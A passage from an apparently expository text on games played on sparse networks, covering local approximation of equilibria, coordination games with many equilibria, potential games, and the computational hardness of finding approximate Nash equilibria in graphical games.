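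With ρ = 0.5 and M = 1, an error of at most 0.01 requires a radius of k = 8 links, because 2 × 0.5⁸ is about 0.008. That radius includes 17 players on a ring, 145 on a square grid and 13,121 on a tree where everyone has four neighbours. With ρ = 0.9 the radius has to be 51, which includes only 103 players on a ring but everyone in a random 4-regular network of a million players, so there the bound doesn't justify leaving any players out.

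If all players choose the actions they would choose in their own local games, the resulting profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium in the every-player version, and ε shrinks in proportion to ρ^k. In the linear game with β = 0.5 and k = 8, each action is within 0.008 of its equilibrium value and each target within 0.004, so every action is within 0.012 of the player's best response. Regret is then at most 0.00007, as long as no target leaves the permitted range. Every player on a sparse network can therefore have low regret without knowing the whole network, but each needs to know their own surroundings.

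Knowing the equilibrium actions of the players on the boundary of a region can replace knowing about everything beyond it. For example, if a researcher knows the equilibrium actions of all the players in a village who have links to outsiders, she can compute the other villagers' equilibrium actions by repeatedly applying their best responses. The error is at most ρ^k M after k rounds and tends to zero as k grows.

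The actions of distant players are also nearly independent if the players' personal parameters are independent. Up to an error of ρ⁸, each player's action depends only on parameters within seven links, and for two players 16 links apart these neighbourhoods do not overlap. With ρ = 0.5 and actions between 0 and 1, the covariance of their actions is at most 0.016.

Finally, Neuman and Tuschmann prove a convergence theorem for games in which all players have the same set of permitted actions. If the networks with their players' parameters have a local weak limit, then the networks with their equilibrium actions converge to the limit network with its equilibrium actions. The weaker version of the theorem concerns shares of players averaged over all the networks that might form. The stronger, quenched version concerns the shares in the network that actually forms, and it assumes that the parameters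 and links converge in this stronger sense too. The theorem gives no rate of convergence.

In the linear game, such a limit describes variation in actions that a single number cannot. Suppose β = 0.5, half the players have a = 0.2 and the other half have a = 0.4, and they are placed on a random 4-regular network. The average action is close to 0.6, as in a dense network, but players of the same type no longer choose nearly the same action. The average action of a player's neighbours has a standard deviation of about 0.06 across players, so actions within each type have a standard deviation of about 0.03, however many players there are.

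### Stronger feedback and all-or-nothing choices

The condition ρ < 1 excludes every game in which players choose among finitely many actions. Even if players can randomise, their expected payoff is linear in their own probabilities, so γ_U is zero. In the example with one-way links, the average was still predictable because the private costs were spread out, but the same costs allowed a range of equilibria when the links were two-way.

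When players are identical, the range of equilibrium averages can be very wide. In *Coordination problems on networks revisited*, Dall'Asta studies a game in which a player acts if at least a share θ of their neighbours do. If θ is 0.4 for everyone, the mean-field equation has two solutions, nobody acting and everybody acting. But on a random network where everyone has three neighbours, Dall'Asta finds exponentially many equilibria, with every average from 0 to 1.

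This is possible because of loops. With three neighbours and θ = 0.4, a player acts only if at least two neighbours do. If only the players on a loop act, each of them has two active neighbours, and everyone else stays out as long as no outsider has two neighbours on the loop. Adding more active loops raises the average a little at a time. Similarly, the players on a loop can stay inactive when everyone else acts, because each of them has only one active neighbour.

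With four neighbours and θ = 0.35, a player still needs two active neighbours, but now there are many equilibria with low or moderate participation, one with full participation, and none in between. An inactive player can have at most one active neighbour, so at least three must be inactive. Small groups in a random 4-regular network are too tree-like to give each member three links within the group, so the inactive players must be either numerous or absent. These results come from the cavity method, a technique from statistical physics that is exact on trees but not proved for this use on random networks.

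A single player can also start a cascade when links are sparse. If everyone has three neighbours and θ is 0.3, one active neighbour is enough to make a player adopt, so a single adopter on a connected network can bring in the whole population. In a dense network, one adopter barely changes anyone's neighbour average.

Dall'Asta also simulated which equilibria players reach when they revise one at a time. On 4-regular networks with θ = 0.35, participation ended low if few players were active at first, but jumped to everybody if the initial share was above a critical value. When half the players were active at first and thresholds varied, neither the Bayesian equilibrium nor simple mean-field equations described the outcome well. An approximation that tracked the dependence between linked players' choices was more accurate. With two-way links and strong complements, the degree-only equation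 can therefore be inaccurate even for the average.

The local weak limit may not contain enough information when feedback is strong. For example, a random network in which everyone has four neighbours looks locally like the same tree whether links form without restriction or only between buyers and sellers. With the falling response 1 − 2z, the buyer-seller network has an equilibrium in which every buyer chooses 1 and every seller chooses 0. The unrestricted network almost surely has no equilibrium in which half the players choose 1 and the other half choose 0, because that would require two groups with no links inside either. The two networks differ in their long loops, which the local limit does not capture. When ρ is below 1, influence fades before it can travel around these loops.

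For games with a potential, Neuman and Tuschmann partly avoid the need for the contraction condition. The usual potential sums contributions from all players, so it may be infinite on an infinite network. They instead use the root player's expected contribution, where a player's contribution is its private cost plus half the cost attached to each of its links. The mass-transport principle ensures that this quantity responds to a change in behaviour as the root player's own cost does. If each player's cost is convex in their own action, any minimiser of this potential is an equilibrium, and if the potential itself is convex, every equilibrium is a minimiser.

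The implications for finite networks are limited in two ways. The convergence theorem shows that the potential of a *fixed* rule of behaviour converges along a sequence of networks, which is weaker than convergence of the equilibria. The framework also requires players in identical positions to act alike. In the game with response 1 − 2z on the 4-regular tree, all positions are identical, so the framework allows the equilibrium where everyone chooses 1/3 but excludes the one where players who choose 1 have only neighbours who choose 0, and vice versa.

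### How hard equilibria are to compute

When ρ is below 1, repeated best responses quickly give an approximate equilibrium. Computer scientists have shown that no method is likely to work as quickly for all games on sparse networks. They study *graphical games*, in which each player has a table giving their payoff for every combination of their own action and the actions of the players they observe. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and players may randomise.

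If every player in a two-action game chooses by tossing a fair coin, each plays a best response at least half the time, so regret is at most 1/2. *Tight Inapproximability for Graphical Games* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2022) proves that improving on this guarantee is hard, because finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is *PPAD-complete* for every constant ε below 1/2. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general algorithm for finding one, and a PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class.

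A stricter definition of approximate equilibrium requires every action that a player uses with positive probability to have a payoff within ε of the best. Deligkas and colleagues find the exact threshold below which computing such an equilibrium becomes hard in two-action games where each player observes at most d others, with d at least 2. A fast algorithm achieves ε = 1 − 2/(2^d + 1), and achieving any smaller constant is PPAD-complete. The threshold is 0.6 for d = 2 and 0.88 for d = 4, so even crude approximations are hard to compute when players observe up to four others.

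The proof builds a circuit out of players. A player who earns 1 for doing the opposite of the player they observe works as a NOT gate. A player who observes two others, and earns 1 for acting if both act and for not acting otherwise, works as an AND gate. A third kind of gadget turns intermediate probabilities into clear choices. The circuit contains loops, and finding an equilibrium means finding values that are consistent around every loop.

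*Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) showed that finding an ε-approximate equilibrium is hard for some small constant ε in *polymatrix* games, where each player's payoff is a sum over links, on networks where everyone has three neighbours. The problem may remain hard even if a small share of players are exempt from the equilibrium condition. According to *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026), Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein showed this for networks of degree three, assuming an unproved conjecture about PPAD.

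These worst-case results imply that no fast algorithm handles every game on a sparse network, unless every problem in PPAD has one. A particular game may still be easy. With two actions and rising best responses, for instance, players who start from 0 reach an equilibrium after at most n switches. The results also do not imply that a typical random network is hard, because the proof relies on choosing every link and payoff. A large random network will contain copies of each small gadget, but not the circuit that joins them.

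*Approximating Nash Equilibrium in Random Graphical Games* (Yau, 2021) gives an algorithm for approximating Nash equilibria of polymatrix games on Erdős–Rényi graphs. The algorithm assumes that each link contributes at most a constant divided by the average degree to a player's payoff. For a fixed accuracy and number of actions, it runs in time polynomial in the number of players and succeeds with high probability over the draw of the network. It works because summary statistics of the neighbours' actions capture most of their effect, as in the mean-field reduction.

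The theorem requires an average degree of at least k⁸/ε⁸ × (log n)³, where k is the number of actions and the constant for single links is 1. With two actions and ε = 0.1, a network needs roughly 10¹⁵ players before any player can have that many neighbours. The result therefore shows that randomness can remove the hardness in principle, but it does not apply to networks of realistic size at that accuracy. It also excludes random networks with a fixed average degree. For general payoffs on those networks, the worst-case proofs and Yau's algorithm leave open whether finding an approximate equilibrium is usually easy.
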